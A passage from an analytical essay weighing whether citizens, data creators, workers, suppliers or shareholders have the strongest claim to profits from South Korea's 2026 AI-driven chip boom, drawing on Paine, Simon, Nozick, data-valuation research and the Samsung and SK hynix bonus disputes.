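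Modern supporters of a dividend often quote Paine. Jeremy Lent, in *You Are Owed a Dividend*, repeats his line that the payment is "not charity but a right", and describes it as each person's share in a civilisation their ancestors built. Paine's main argument doesn't quite fit this description, because it depends on nobody having made the land, whereas people made the things Lent has in mind, including electricity, medicine and the internet. Paine explicitly let those who improved the land keep the value of their improvements.

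A chip factory needs little land for the money it earns, so the ground-rent argument gives the public only a small claim on Samsung. In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Kuba Dziedzicki (2026) responded to Kim's idea by suggesting a tax on the value of land, especially the land under factories that make equipment for AI. George, a nineteenth-century American economist, wanted to tax land because its value comes from the community around it. A field in Yongin became more valuable when the government promised it power, water and roads, but so did the flats and shops nearby. Anyone who sold land to the chipmakers at the higher price has also already taken some of the gain. A consistent follower of George would tax all of these owners, many of whom have nothing to do with chips.

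Paine's second argument fits Samsung better. He wrote that a person alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich. He argued that wealth beyond what someone's own hands can produce comes from living in society, so its owner owes part of it back.

Two hundred years later Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, tried to estimate how large that part was. In *UBI and the Flat Tax*, a short essay from 2000, he compared incomes in rich and poor countries. The gap was far too big for effort or talent to explain, so he attributed it mainly to social capital, meaning a society's accumulated knowledge and its ability to organise and govern itself. He guessed that social capital produced at least 90 percent of income in countries such as the United States. Korea illustrates his point. An engineer there in 1965 was presumably as clever as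 one in 2026 but earned a small fraction as much.

Simon thought an income tax of 90 percent could be defended on moral grounds, but he suggested 70 percent. That would leave people with 30 percent of their income, three times what he thought they had earned. About half of the proceeds would fund existing government programmes, and the rest would pay every American about 8,000 dollars a year.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on the economist Robert Solow's finding that American output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that extra machinery accounted for only an eighth of the increase. Solow attributed the rest to technical change in a broad sense. Alperovitz and Daly argued that most of today's wealth therefore comes from inherited knowledge, which no living person can claim to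 have earned. Even inventors usually add little to it, they argued, because someone else would soon have made the same discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day. One could say the same of high-bandwidth memory, which SK hynix made first and Samsung and Micron later learned to make.

These estimates show that nobody gets rich alone. I doubt anyone seriously disputes that.

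They are much less useful for dividing up a profit. Simon's method was to imagine taking society away and see how much income disappears. But Samsung's profit would disappear without Samsung as well as without the public inputs, so by this test each side is responsible for all of it.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to split such a sum. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If the company and the public are both indispensable, each gets half. If the workers, the foreign inventors and the American customers are also counted, and all five are indispensable, the public gets a fifth. The public's share therefore depends on how many contributors one counts, and the public contribution argument includes no rule for deciding that.

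A common objection is that companies that failed had access to the same public inputs. Three companies took part in South Korea's 4-megabit project, but by 2001 one had left the business, another was nearly bankrupt, and only Samsung was doing well. In 2009, Japan put 30 billion yen of public money into its memory maker Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Schools and subsidies can't explain why Samsung succeeded where others did not, so the difference must come from management, the workforce and luck.

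This limits how much credit the public can take, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is only that the profits depend on public inputs. Those inputs can be necessary without being sufficient. The failures may even strengthen the public's case. An investor who backs ten companies and loses everything on eight needs a large return from the other two. Similarly, a state that pays for failures like Elpida has some reason to want a larger return from successes like Samsung.

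Robert Nozick makes a more basic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that people own whatever they acquired justly or received from a rightful owner who gave or sold it freely, no matter how much society contributed to it. Samsung licensed its first designs, hired engineers who accepted the wages, and sold chips to customers who wanted them. On Nozick's view, if each of those steps was fair, the profit belongs to the shareholders.

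Nozick also considered benefits that nobody asked for. He imagined that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system to entertain the street, and each of them gives up a day to run it. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, since people can't hand out benefits and then demand payment for them. He added that what we gain from the efforts of long-forgotten people does not create a "general floating debt" for today's society to collect.

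This objection works well against Alperovitz and Daly, since Samsung never asked anyone to develop calculus and it isn't clear why the Korean government should collect for it. It is a poor reply to the argument from Korean subsidies, because the chipmakers lobbied for the tax credits and claimed them every year. Nozick's theory also requires that the original holdings be just, and that past injustices be corrected. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Korean governments controlled the banks and directed cheap loans to favoured industrial groups, while ordinary savers earned less than they would have in a free market, so it is hard to defend the results as the outcome of voluntary exchange.

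So the claim is weak when it rests on everything humanity has learned, and much stronger when it rests on particular support that Koreans paid for and the companies sought. Kim's "industrial base" is somewhere in between. Unlike Simon's social capital, it explains why Koreans in particular should benefit, but it doesn't explain as well why all of them should benefit equally. The people who accepted low wages and poor returns on their savings in the 1970s are now old, and many are dead. Taken literally, the argument would favour stronger pensions over start-up capital for the young, both of which are on Kim's list of possible uses. Supporters can answer that children inherit their parents' claims, but then they have to say what happens to immigrants and to the children of Koreans who moved abroad.

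### Have the companies already paid?

AI companies pay their engineers, their power bills and their taxes. Many people think they owe nothing more, just as a baker who has paid for flour owes the miller no share of the bakery.

Companies have sometimes paid too little for what the public supplied. Between 2021 and 2023 Korea's state-controlled power company, KEPCO, made operating losses of more than 40 trillion won because it sold electricity for less than it cost to supply. Chipmakers, as very large users, were among those who benefited. The government has since raised prices for big factories much more than for homes. Such underpayment is the kind of debt Dans describes in his July column, and it is fairly easy to deal with because someone can calculate the shortfall and charge for it. People who live beside new power lines may also have a claim, but to compensation for themselves rather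 than a dividend for the whole country.

Defenders of the public contribution argument reply that paying for an input is different from sharing the return. A landlord who rents a garage to a start-up gets only rent, however large the company grows, while a friend who puts up a tenth of the money gets a tenth of the company. On this view, the public has been treated as a landlord when it was really an investor. Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* calls the public a shareholder of AI companies "in all but name", though it asks for useful technology in return, not money.

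Dans moves between treating the public as a landlord and as an investor. If AI companies paid every cost they cause, as he demands in July, the public would have no further claim as a landlord. His June question about the surplus only makes sense if the public is also an investor.

The public already gets a share of the return through corporate tax. A company's electricity bill stays the same when the price of memory doubles, but its tax rises with its profit. Korea's top rate is 25 percent on profits earned from 2026, or 27.5 percent with local tax, so roughly 275 billion won of an extra trillion won in profit goes to the public before any credits. In a bad year, the public gets little or nothing. The tax is therefore much like a non-voting stake of about a quarter of the company. The usual reply, that existing payments cover the inputs but give society no share of the gains, is wrong about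 corporate tax, the most important of those payments.

A defender can still say that a quarter is too little, but the argument doesn't establish how much the companies should pay. Simon's 90 percent would justify taking nearly everything, and a count of public research grants might justify less than the companies pay now.

A stronger argument is that corporate tax covers what the state does for all companies, with no extra charge for help that only a few receive. Every profitable company of that size in Korea faces the same tax rate, including retailers that get no help with their power lines. Chipmakers also receive a 20 percent tax credit on their factories, so they may pay a smaller share of their profit in tax than a supermarket chain does, even though they got more from the state.

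Governments can charge for this. Hynix's creditors did when they took shares in exchange for its debts, and they were able to sell shares once the company had recovered. In August 2025 the United States government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, most of which Congress had meant as plain subsidies. The Korean parliament could attach a similar condition to future tax credits. Applying one to past credits would be harder to defend, because parliament offered the money to companies that built factories in Korea, and they built them. The public got what it asked for, even if the companies later made far larger profits.

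### Does the argument apply only to AI?

None of the three premises is specific to AI. Hyundai Motor hires from the same universities as Samsung and grew with the help of the same cheap loans, and state banks have rescued Korea's shipbuilders more recently than they rescued SK hynix. Simon applied his estimate to all income, including wages. Lent says all wealth ultimately comes from nature and from what earlier generations left behind. If they are right, an AI dividend is an arbitrary place to begin, and the natural conclusion is higher taxes on everyone who is doing well, including chip engineers with large bonuses.

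Some writers have tried to find something that sets AI apart. In Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), Jay Chaudhary expects the great wealth from AI to come once systems improve themselves and people no longer direct or even understand the work. He argues that no person or company could then claim to have created that wealth, so it should belong to everyone, like oil. He distinguishes this from the argument that taxpayers deserve a stake because they funded the early research.

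The conclusion doesn't follow. A farmer doesn't design a calf, and may not know how a cow makes one, but the calf still belongs to the cow's owner. A company that owns the computers and pays to run them has at least that kind of claim to what they produce. The argument also doesn't support the Korean proposal, because the profits there come from factories that people designed and that thousands of people run.

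Dans has a different reason. AI is a general-purpose technology, like fire, the wheel or electricity, and he thinks companies may get rich by building on such a technology but shouldn't own it. This is a serious worry about power, but it has little to do with who contributed what. A dividend wouldn't address it, because one company could pay every citizen a yearly cheque and still control all of AI. Competition, or rules that open the technology to others, would do more.

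The size of the profits is a more promising difference. Much of what the chipmakers earned in 2026 looks like economic rent, income beyond what they needed to keep making memory. Shareholders did not expect it when they invested, and the companies would have built most of the same factories for less. That may be a good reason to tax such profits more heavily, but it would be just as good a reason if the public had contributed nothing.

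Korean chipmakers do stand out for how much special help they receive, which supports tougher terms for chip subsidies, whether or not the chips are used for AI. Kim's proposal doesn't depend on the public contribution argument, since it would only spend tax the chipmakers already owe. The argument would matter if a government asked them to pay more than other companies do.

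## Are AI companies in debt to the people whose data they use?

Samsung can point to its wages, power bills and taxes as what it has given back. Developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, can do the same, but their models also needed enormous amounts of text and images made by other people, and the developers paid nothing for most of it. This makes the public contribution argument stronger against them than against the chipmakers.

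### How a model uses other people's work

A developer collects text, including web pages, books, computer code and forum posts. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model guesses each token from the ones before it. After every batch of guesses, the software slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model to make the right tokens more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can write grammatical sentences, state facts and produce working code. It can then run without the original text, though it can reproduce some passages that came up often. Image generators learn from pictures and captions in a similar way.

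Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free web archive. When Gizmodo wrote about it, the archive held more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years. Meta also trained its assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to hire people to write the training text for 64 language models. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A novel would cost 150 dollars at that rate. Even so, the estimated cost of writing the training text was roughly 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model.

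The cost of replacing the text is a good measure of the work that went into it, but not of a debt. No developer would have paid that much, and people wrote most of the text for their own reasons, long before they had heard of language models. A farmer who had to buy the rain that falls on his fields would go bankrupt, but he doesn't owe anyone for it. Unlike the rain, the text was made by people, so they may have a claim to something, though not to the full cost of replacing it.

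Hardly any of this applies to Samsung or SK hynix. A memory chip works the same way whatever text is stored on it. Developers do buy memory to train and run models made from other people's writing, but if a publisher doesn't pay its authors, the authors have a complaint against the publisher, not the firm that sold it a printing press. Developers probably had more money to spend on memory because they got their text for free, but that is equally true of everything else they bought, including electricity.

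### Is data a common resource like oil?

Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, used the data argument to defend Kim Yong-beom a few days after his post. Her column, which the Taipei Times reprinted on 19 May 2026, grants that Kim's critics are right about Norway, since natural resources differ from private technology companies. But she argues that "AI model builders" used a different common resource, the data and creativity of billions of people, often without consent or payment. In her view, this makes the public's claim to a share of the gains harder to dismiss.

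Thorbecke names the right companies in her best argument, which is about data, but they are mostly American developers. Kim's dividend would come from Korean tax revenue, which comes largely from the chip boom. A reader could therefore accept everything Thorbecke writes about data and still think that Samsung's shareholders owe nothing extra. She also argues that a dividend would cost less than a populist backlash. That argument does apply to Korea, but it is a reason to think a dividend would be prudent, not that it is owed.

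Data also differs from oil in that using it doesn't use it up. A writer still has the article after a model has trained on it, though the writer can lose out if readers ask a chatbot instead of visiting the website. Ownership is different too. In Norway and Alaska the state owned the oil, but most writing on the internet belongs to the people who wrote it, and copyright usually covers even a blog post. If developers took something without paying, they would most obviously owe those writers, who are at best a rough match for "the public".

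People disagree about whether the developers took anything. Developers compare training to someone learning Spanish from free websites and becoming a translator, who doesn't owe the websites a share of her income. Authors reply that a translator doesn't copy millions of works or compete with all their authors at once. The courts have given mixed answers. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books, but did not extend that to keeping a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars per book, to settle the case. That money was for the piracy, and it went to authors and publishers rather than to citizens.

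People also get something back for their data. Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, mention the view that free search engines and chatbots are already a kind of dividend. The public was not asked about this exchange, and Vincent and Hecht respond that people might not consider it a good deal.

### Why is one person's share so hard to calculate?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2024 that individual creators tend to overestimate what their content is worth to AI, according to Tangermann's *Zuckerberg Says It's Fine to Train AI on Your Data*. Meta used the same idea to defend itself in a copyright case, arguing that any single book was essentially worthless to its model, as Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, has discussed. An expert witness said that one book changed the model's results on standard tests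 by less than 0.06 percent.

Meta is probably right about the single book. The usual way to check is to train the model twice, once with the book and once without it, and compare the results. Because the model also trains on trillions of words from other people, the difference is too small to notice. But applying this test to everyone in turn gives the absurd result that nobody's writing made a noticeable difference, even though the model couldn't have been trained without it.

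A small case in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) shows why. A model learns to recognise four kinds of thing from eight examples: three of the first kind, two each of the second and third, and one of the fourth. The model does as well as before if one of the first three examples is removed, but gets that whole kind wrong if all three are. If eight different people had supplied the examples, the test would give seven of them nothing, although the model needs their examples as a group.

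The Shapley value, the same averaging method that could split Samsung's profit between the company and the public, does better because its shares add up to the total value. It gives each of the first three people a third of their group's value, each of the next four half, and the last person a full share. But the last person gets three times as much as each of the first three for the same amount of work, just because nobody else happened to supply a similar example.

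It is also impossible to compute exactly at scale, because the exact method needs a trained model for every possible combination of contributors. That means 256 models for eight people, and the number doubles with each person added. Researchers use approximations, but Vincent and Hecht found that seemingly minor choices in the method can greatly change how much each person gets. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) also points out a loss of privacy, since a company has to collect everyone's data before it can work out whose was valuable, including data from people who will then receive almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages don't record their author in a form that software can read, let alone include a way to pay the author.

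A few texts can have an outsized effect on how models handle a narrow topic, though most people's writing does not. *Small edits, large models* (2026) argues that 125 Wikipedia edits were enough to influence how leading models handle questions about animal welfare.

The group's claim still has some merit. One worker who walks out won't stop a car factory, but nobody concludes that the workforce should get no wages. Vincent replied to Zuckerberg in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value …?* (2024) that a single creator's work matters little only if creators can never bargain together. If everyone withdrew their data, model production would nearly stop.

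### What would each person get?

Suppose a developer makes $10 billion in profit a year, and half of it is due to data from a billion other people. If the developer paid out that half in equal shares, each person would get $5 a year.

Both the profit and the half of the credit given to data are assumptions. If data deserved all the credit, the payment would be ten dollars. If data got half the credit but five developers each made the same profit, the payments would total 25 dollars. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however much text it had used.

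Paying by the word would help prolific writers only a little. If the training text contained 10 trillion words, the same 5 billion dollars would come to a twentieth of a cent per word. A 70,000-word novel would earn its author 35 dollars a year, and a 2,000-word blog post would earn one dollar. If it cost a dollar to identify each contributor and send the money, the blogger would get nothing.

Korea's tax surplus is far larger. The government expects 2026 tax revenue to beat its forecast by 63.2 trillion won, which is about 1.2 million won, or roughly 900 dollars, for each of the country's 51 million people. So the argument from data explains better than most why a company might owe something, but it wouldn't produce a large dividend unless developers' profits became far bigger than in this example.

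### Vincent's avoidable tax

In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (June 2026), Vincent suggested a way around the problem of individual shares. The law would presume that part of the profit from any highly capable AI system comes from shared human data, and companies could reduce their tax by proving otherwise.

The presumption is reasonable for now. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and on text that other models wrote, but Vincent argues that these methods still depend heavily on human data somewhere in the process. A company that wanted to lower its tax would go through five steps:

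1. List its data sources.
2. State how it obtained each one, for instance under a licence or from its own staff.
3. Supply proof, such as contracts.
4. Show how heavily it used each source in training.
5. Run experiments, such as training test models without a source, to find out which abilities the source contributed to.

Independent auditors would review the evidence, tax authorities would set the rules, and courts would settle disputes. In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in economic rent, and the law presumes that half of it came from shared data. If the company can trace half of the relevant data to licensed or otherwise acceptable sources, its taxable amount falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. The tax would be a percentage of that amount, so a company that accounted for all of the data would pay almost nothing. Companies with more capable models would face a higher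 rate or have more to account for.

The tax cleverly shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which knows what it trained on, so nobody has to work out what a particular blogger added. It would fall on firms that profit from AI systems, even if another company built them. Samsung could owe it for the AI features in its phones, but not for the memory chips that earn nearly all of its profit.

Vincent calls one half a placeholder, and the proposal gives no better number. He also lists several problems, including the risk that companies will gain influence over the auditors. Another problem is that the fifth step can miss the contribution of sources that contain the same facts. Suppose a developer licenses an encyclopaedia and also copies thousands of web pages that repeat its facts. A test model trained without the encyclopaedia does just as well, and so does one trained without the web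 pages, so each source seems to have contributed nothing. The company would naturally show the auditors the experiment without the web pages. To prevent this, the auditors would have to choose the experiments themselves and run many of them.

### Would licences or a flat payment work better?

Licensing has the advantage that someone agrees to a price before the developer uses the data. It already works for owners of large archives. For example, *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) reports that News Corp agreed to a deal worth about 250 million dollars over five years.

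Data licensing works much less well for the people who did the writing. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known data deals and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with the creators. Only one of those six had a published amount, 2,500 dollars. Reddit had data licences worth 203 million dollars by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote its posts received none of that money.

This is also a problem for Vincent's tax. If a licence from Reddit counts as acceptable, a developer could cut its tax by paying Reddit while the writers get nothing. Vincent wants "healthy" data markets in which creators can bargain collectively, so the rules would have to reject licences from platforms that keep all the money, or the tax would mainly enrich website owners.

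A flat payment avoids having to measure the value of each person's data. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, proposed an "AI Dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil payments. Companies would pay a small fee for what their models produce, and every American resident would get an equal share. (Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, later used the same name for his own proposal.) A prolific novelist would get the same as someone who has never posted anything. That is unfair to the novelist, but paying people by the value of their data may not be much fairer. Vincent and Hecht warn that it could mostly help people who are already well off.

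A bigger problem is that a dividend paid only to residents leaves out foreigners whose data the companies used. Vincent and Hecht point out that if California taxed AI companies and divided the money among Californians, it would in effect value everyone else's data at zero. Korean bloggers would get nothing from an American dividend, even if American models had trained on everything they wrote. Vincent would prefer a global fund but considers national funds that pass on part of their revenue more realistic.

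Licences make sense where an identifiable owner can bargain. For other data, the best option is probably a tax that funds things many people use, because developers owe something to a very large group but almost no calculable amount to each member. Vincent's earlier work on data dividends similarly recommended taxing dependence on collective data to fund public goods.

### President Lee's data dividend

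On 1 December 2026 President Lee suggested a different kind of "data dividend". At a cabinet meeting, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was presenting "AI for Everyone", a national service based on Korean models that was due to open on 15 December. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Sang Kim, 2026) had described it in September as free and without usage limits. Bae called the free access its first advantage, but Lee disagreed. According to *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (Choi Ki-chang, 2026), he said that people undervalue free things and should pay something, even if they get the money back.

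Lee asked ministers to consider rewarding people who use Korean AI, since their use produces data that improves the models. He also suggested giving people AI vouchers to spend with the company of their choice, so that companies would have to compete for users. Bae suggested giving people mileage points if they shared data from their activity on the service, Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*.

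The main purpose was to attract users. Lee said that people would need a considerable advantage to choose the service over the AI they already use (Moon Sun-young, 2026, *李대통령, ‘모두의 AI’에 데이터 배당 제안…“세계 최고 AI 모델 같이 만들자”*). The plan is therefore closer to an airline's loyalty scheme than to repaying a debt. A novelist whose books were used to train a model years ago would get nothing without using the service, and even then could get less than a heavy user who had never published anything. A voucher also subsidizes buying AI, so the money ends up with an AI company.

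Paying for future data is much easier than paying for past data, because the service can identify its users, ask for their consent and tell them the price in advance. But if the reward depends on the amount of use, some people will ask pointless questions to collect points. Vincent and Hecht expect spam from any scheme that pays a fixed sum per search or review, and they cite a concern that people who need the money will share more about themselves than is good for them. Bae's points system would need to limit both the spam and the oversharing.

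Lee had tried something closer to repayment when he was governor of Gyeonggi Province. In February 2020, the province paid residents a share of the revenue from data on how they had used their local currency cards between April and December 2019. The cardholders had consented to this use of their data. The province credited 120 won, about ten American cents, to each of 360,782 cards (Gyeonggi Province, 2020).

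## Do workers, suppliers or shareholders have a stronger claim than citizens?

In the month that Kim Yong-beom proposed returning part of the gains from the chip boom to all citizens, Samsung's workers threatened to strike for a bigger share of them. Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon soon argued that suppliers deserved a share too, and Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan complained that shareholders had been left out of the discussion. They were all talking about Korean chipmakers, not AI model developers.

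### How Samsung's workers won their bonuses

The dispute at Samsung began with a bonus deal at its rival SK hynix, which agreed in 2025 to put 10 percent of its operating profit into employee bonuses every year for ten years. SK hynix made 47.2 trillion won that year, and Breeze in Busan's *Where Korea's AI Dividend Goes* (2026) calculates that an employee on a salary of 100 million won earned a bonus of about 148 million won. Samsung capped its bonuses at half of annual salary. According to Samsung's union, SK hynix workers received more than three times as much as its members.

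Samsung long had a policy of keeping unions out, but JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that membership in one union there rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026.

The union at first wanted 10 percent of operating profit, the same share as at SK hynix. After talks collapsed in late March and Samsung announced a record quarterly profit of 57.2 trillion won on 7 April, the union raised its demand to 15 percent. Brokers expected Samsung to make about 300 trillion won in the full year, so the workers were asking for about 45 trillion. The Investor pointed out that this was more than the 37.7 trillion won Samsung had spent on research and development in 2025, and about four times the 11.1 trillion it had paid in dividends to its 4.2 million shareholders.

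On 23 April three unions held a rally at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. The unions counted 40,000 people and the police 30,000, according to The Korea Times (2026). A shareholders' group planned a counter-rally across the road. Union leader Choi Seung-ho threatened an 18-day strike from 21 May, which his union said would cost Samsung more than 1 trillion won a day. The prime minister gave a similar estimate. The press also reported a figure of 100 trillion won for the whole strike, but that is more than five times the total of those daily estimates over 18 days.

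Talks broke down several more times before Kim Young-hoon, a former labour activist, stepped in to mediate on the afternoon of 20 May. The two sides reached a deal ninety minutes before the strike deadline. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*, Samsung would put 10.5 percent of an agreed measure of performance, in practice the chip division's operating profit, into a new bonus pool with no cap on individual payments. Management had offered 10 percent with the cap. Removing the cap mattered far more than the extra half a percentage point. With the cap, an engineer on 100 million won would have received a bonus of at most 50 million, and the same engineer can now expect several hundred million.

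Samsung pays the new bonus in its own shares, on top of the older cash bonus. SamMobile (2026) reported that the scheme runs for ten years but pays out only if annual profit exceeds 200 trillion won through 2028 and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. Samsung had already made 254 trillion won by the end of September, so the 2026 bonus will probably be paid. On 27 May, nearly 74 percent of those voting approved the deal, which also raised wages by an average of 6.2 percent.

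### How much did each worker get?

Reports of the individual amounts vary. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) gives about 370,000 dollars for each of roughly 78,000 employees. That looks too high for an average, since a profit of 300 trillion won would create a new pool of 31.5 trillion, or about 400 million won (roughly 270,000 dollars) each. The higher figures make more sense for the memory business, for which *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung Min-ho, 2026) reports estimates of up to 600 million won.

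From 2027 the whole chip division will share 40 percent of the pool, and its profitable units will share the other 60 percent. Only the memory unit was profitable in early 2026. Workers who make phones and televisions are outside the scheme. The South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers …* (2026) describes a hundredfold gap between them and the chip workers. A smaller union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the deal. By June so many members had left the main union that it had reportedly lost its majority (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

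SK hynix also had a dispute over bonuses. It expected 250 trillion won of operating profit in 2026, which meant a pool of 25 trillion won for about 35,000 employees, or roughly 700 million won each. A year after promising cash, management wanted to pay 60 percent of the bonuses in shares. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that production workers voted this down and then narrowly accepted half in shares. Unions in other industries, including carmaking, began demanding similar schemes.

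The two pools total about 56 trillion won for some 113,000 people, whereas 51 million people would share the 63.2 trillion won tax surplus.

### Did the workers earn it?

The workers made the chips, so they have an obvious claim to something. But their work, like the public's inputs, was already there in the slump of 2023, when Samsung's chip division paid no profit bonus. Their productivity did not rise by hundreds of millions of won per worker in three years.

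Better evidence for the workers would come from comparing companies that had similar machines but different results. SK hynix provides some evidence of this kind, because its engineers succeeded with high-bandwidth memory before Samsung's did. If skilled workers caused that lead, they have a good case for a share of what it earned. Their case is weaker for profit from the worldwide shortage, which raised the price of every manufacturer's memory.

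The strike threat shows that Samsung could not do without its workers for 18 days. The company also needed to keep them from leaving for SK hynix. These are sound business reasons to pay large bonuses, but they don't show that Samsung owed its workers the money.

Minister Kim Jung-kwan objected that workers don't share the risk. At a briefing on 22 June he said investors put in money knowing they may lose it, while workers start from a guaranteed wage, according to Financial News' *Kim Jung-kwan Says Shareholders Should Join Bonus Profit-Sharing Talks* (2026). The new deals expose workers to slightly more risk, since bonuses paid in shares can lose value and SK hynix may defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss. But Kim is still mostly right, because deferring 3 percent of someone's pay is a very mild form of loss-sharing.

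### What about the suppliers?

Kim Young-hoon told Reuters that Samsung's success was the work of its staff and management, but that the company also had 1,700 suppliers and depended on local communities for water and electricity. Lee Jong-sun, of a state-run labour education institute, said that big firms' excess profits rest on the labour of subcontractors' workers.

To tell whether Samsung underpaid any of its suppliers, we would need their contract prices and profit margins over a whole cycle, not just a count of them. If Samsung made a parts maker cut its prices by 10 percent in the slump of 2023 and never restored them, that supplier shared the losses but got none of the gains. It would have a strong claim, which Samsung could settle by paying more for parts. A supplier whose prices held up has little to complain about, and ASML has no complaint because it has no competitor for its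 most advanced machines.

Since October 2023, Korean law has tied many supply prices to the cost of the main raw materials. This helps suppliers when a material such as copper gets more expensive, but it doesn't give them a share of the gains when their customers have a very profitable year.

Higher prices would also go first to the supplier's owners, who could raise wages or keep the money. Yang Kyung-soo, who leads one of the two big union confederations, wants subcontracted workers to bargain for a share directly. A law in force since March 2026 lets them bargain with the main company over working conditions it effectively controls, but it's far from clear that this includes a share of its profits. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, says no third party can decide under current law how much a firm's workers should receive.

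### Have shareholders already had their reward?

Shareholders are legally entitled to whatever remains after a company has paid everyone else, and in a bad year nothing may remain. Some sued SK hynix's chief executive over the bonuses, arguing that the company should not pay out a share of operating profit without their approval.

Shareholders risk losses even in a boom. By late May the KOSPI had gained more than 86 percent in 2026, according to The Next Web's *South Korea's deputy PM says AI wealth must benefit the public* (2026). On 3 December it closed at 5,518, around 30 percent below its May level, although the chipmakers had reported record profits in between. Investors who had held an index fund since New Year were still up about 30 percent, but those who bought in May had lost money.

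Today's shareholders have a weaker claim to have paid for the factories, because most of them bought their shares from other investors, not from Samsung. But they did pay for a right to future profits, including windfalls, and it would be unfair to cancel that right because it turned out to be valuable. The best evidence for their claim would be returns over several cycles, including slumps. If those returns were only just high enough to justify the risk, the profits of 2026 make up for the slump of 2023 and there isn't much to share. If they were far higher, a government could take more without being unfair to anyone.

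Workers' bonuses still leave a large sum for shareholders. SK hynix plans to return 100 trillion won to them for 2026, four times its expected bonus pool.

### Do these claims compete with the citizens' claim?

Citizens' claim is strongest where the state gave chipmakers help that other companies didn't get. At a debate on 23 July, organised by the two union confederations and a committee under the prime minister, the economist Jung Seung-il suggested suspending the chipmakers' tax credits while the boom lasts. Jeong Jong-o (2026) reported that Jung would spend the money on technology and training at smaller suppliers, and on basic science and infrastructure. Jung's proposal would match what chipmakers pay to the help they received more closely than an equal dividend would.

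The claims also apply at different points in the accounts. A company pays its workers and suppliers before it has any profit to tax. The state then takes corporate tax, and the rest belongs to shareholders. Kim Yong-beom's dividend would come out of that tax, so workers, suppliers and shareholders would lose nothing by it.

The bonuses the unions won have probably increased the tax revenue available for a people's dividend. If SK hynix keeps 700 million won as profit, it owes about 175 million in national corporate tax, before credits, and shareholders would owe some tax if the company later paid the profit out to them. If it instead pays the money as a bonus to someone with a taxable salary of 100 million, the company can deduct it, but the employee owes an additional 280 million or so in income tax.

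The public would collect less tax on money paid to suppliers, because much of it would go to small companies and modestly paid workers, whose tax rates are lower. That isn't an argument against paying suppliers.

### The ministers disagree

Kim Young-hoon proposed a "social solidarity wage" at a press meeting on 27 May, the day of the Samsung vote. He took the idea from the Nordic countries. In Sweden from the 1950s, unions and employers negotiated similar pay for similar work across the country, whatever a firm's profits. Weak firms had to improve or close, and the most profitable ones paid less than they could have afforded. This was an awkward policy for Kim to recommend because it held down wages at companies like Samsung, and he had just helped Samsung's workers win very large bonuses. The Swedish policy also left large profits with the owners. In the 1970s the union economist Rudolf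 Meidner proposed moving part of those profits into funds controlled by workers. Sweden tried a weak version in 1984 and scrapped it in the early 1990s.

Kim Young-hoon's own version would leave wages at the top unchanged. He wanted companies that beat their profit targets to share some of the excess, after tax, with suppliers, subcontractors and their workers, for example by paying higher contract prices. The People Power Party called this dangerous state intervention. Kim replied that it was "clearly reinvestment" because better-paid suppliers would attract better staff, according to Reuters' *South Korea labour minister calls on tech firms* (2026).

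On 29 May Kim Jung-kwan wrote that "productive reinvestment" should be the top priority for the profits, meaning new capacity in chips and AI. This position favours shareholders over the other claimants, because a factory that Samsung builds with its profits belongs to Samsung's shareholders. How redistribution would affect investment is a separate question.

The finance and budget ministers leaned towards investment as well, though the budget minister also mentioned the social safety net. The presidential office declined to choose, and its spokesperson said each minister had spoken from the perspective of his own field, Herald Business' *Ministers diverge on what to do with semiconductor boom earnings* reported.

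Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told CNBC on 22 May that "the benefits of AI must also go to the public", and that more companies as large as Samsung would emerge and bring more labour disputes with them. He was also thinking of Hyundai, whose workers were worried about the humanoid robots it was bringing into its factories. He didn't say who should pay or how much, so every minister in the dispute could have agreed with his statement.

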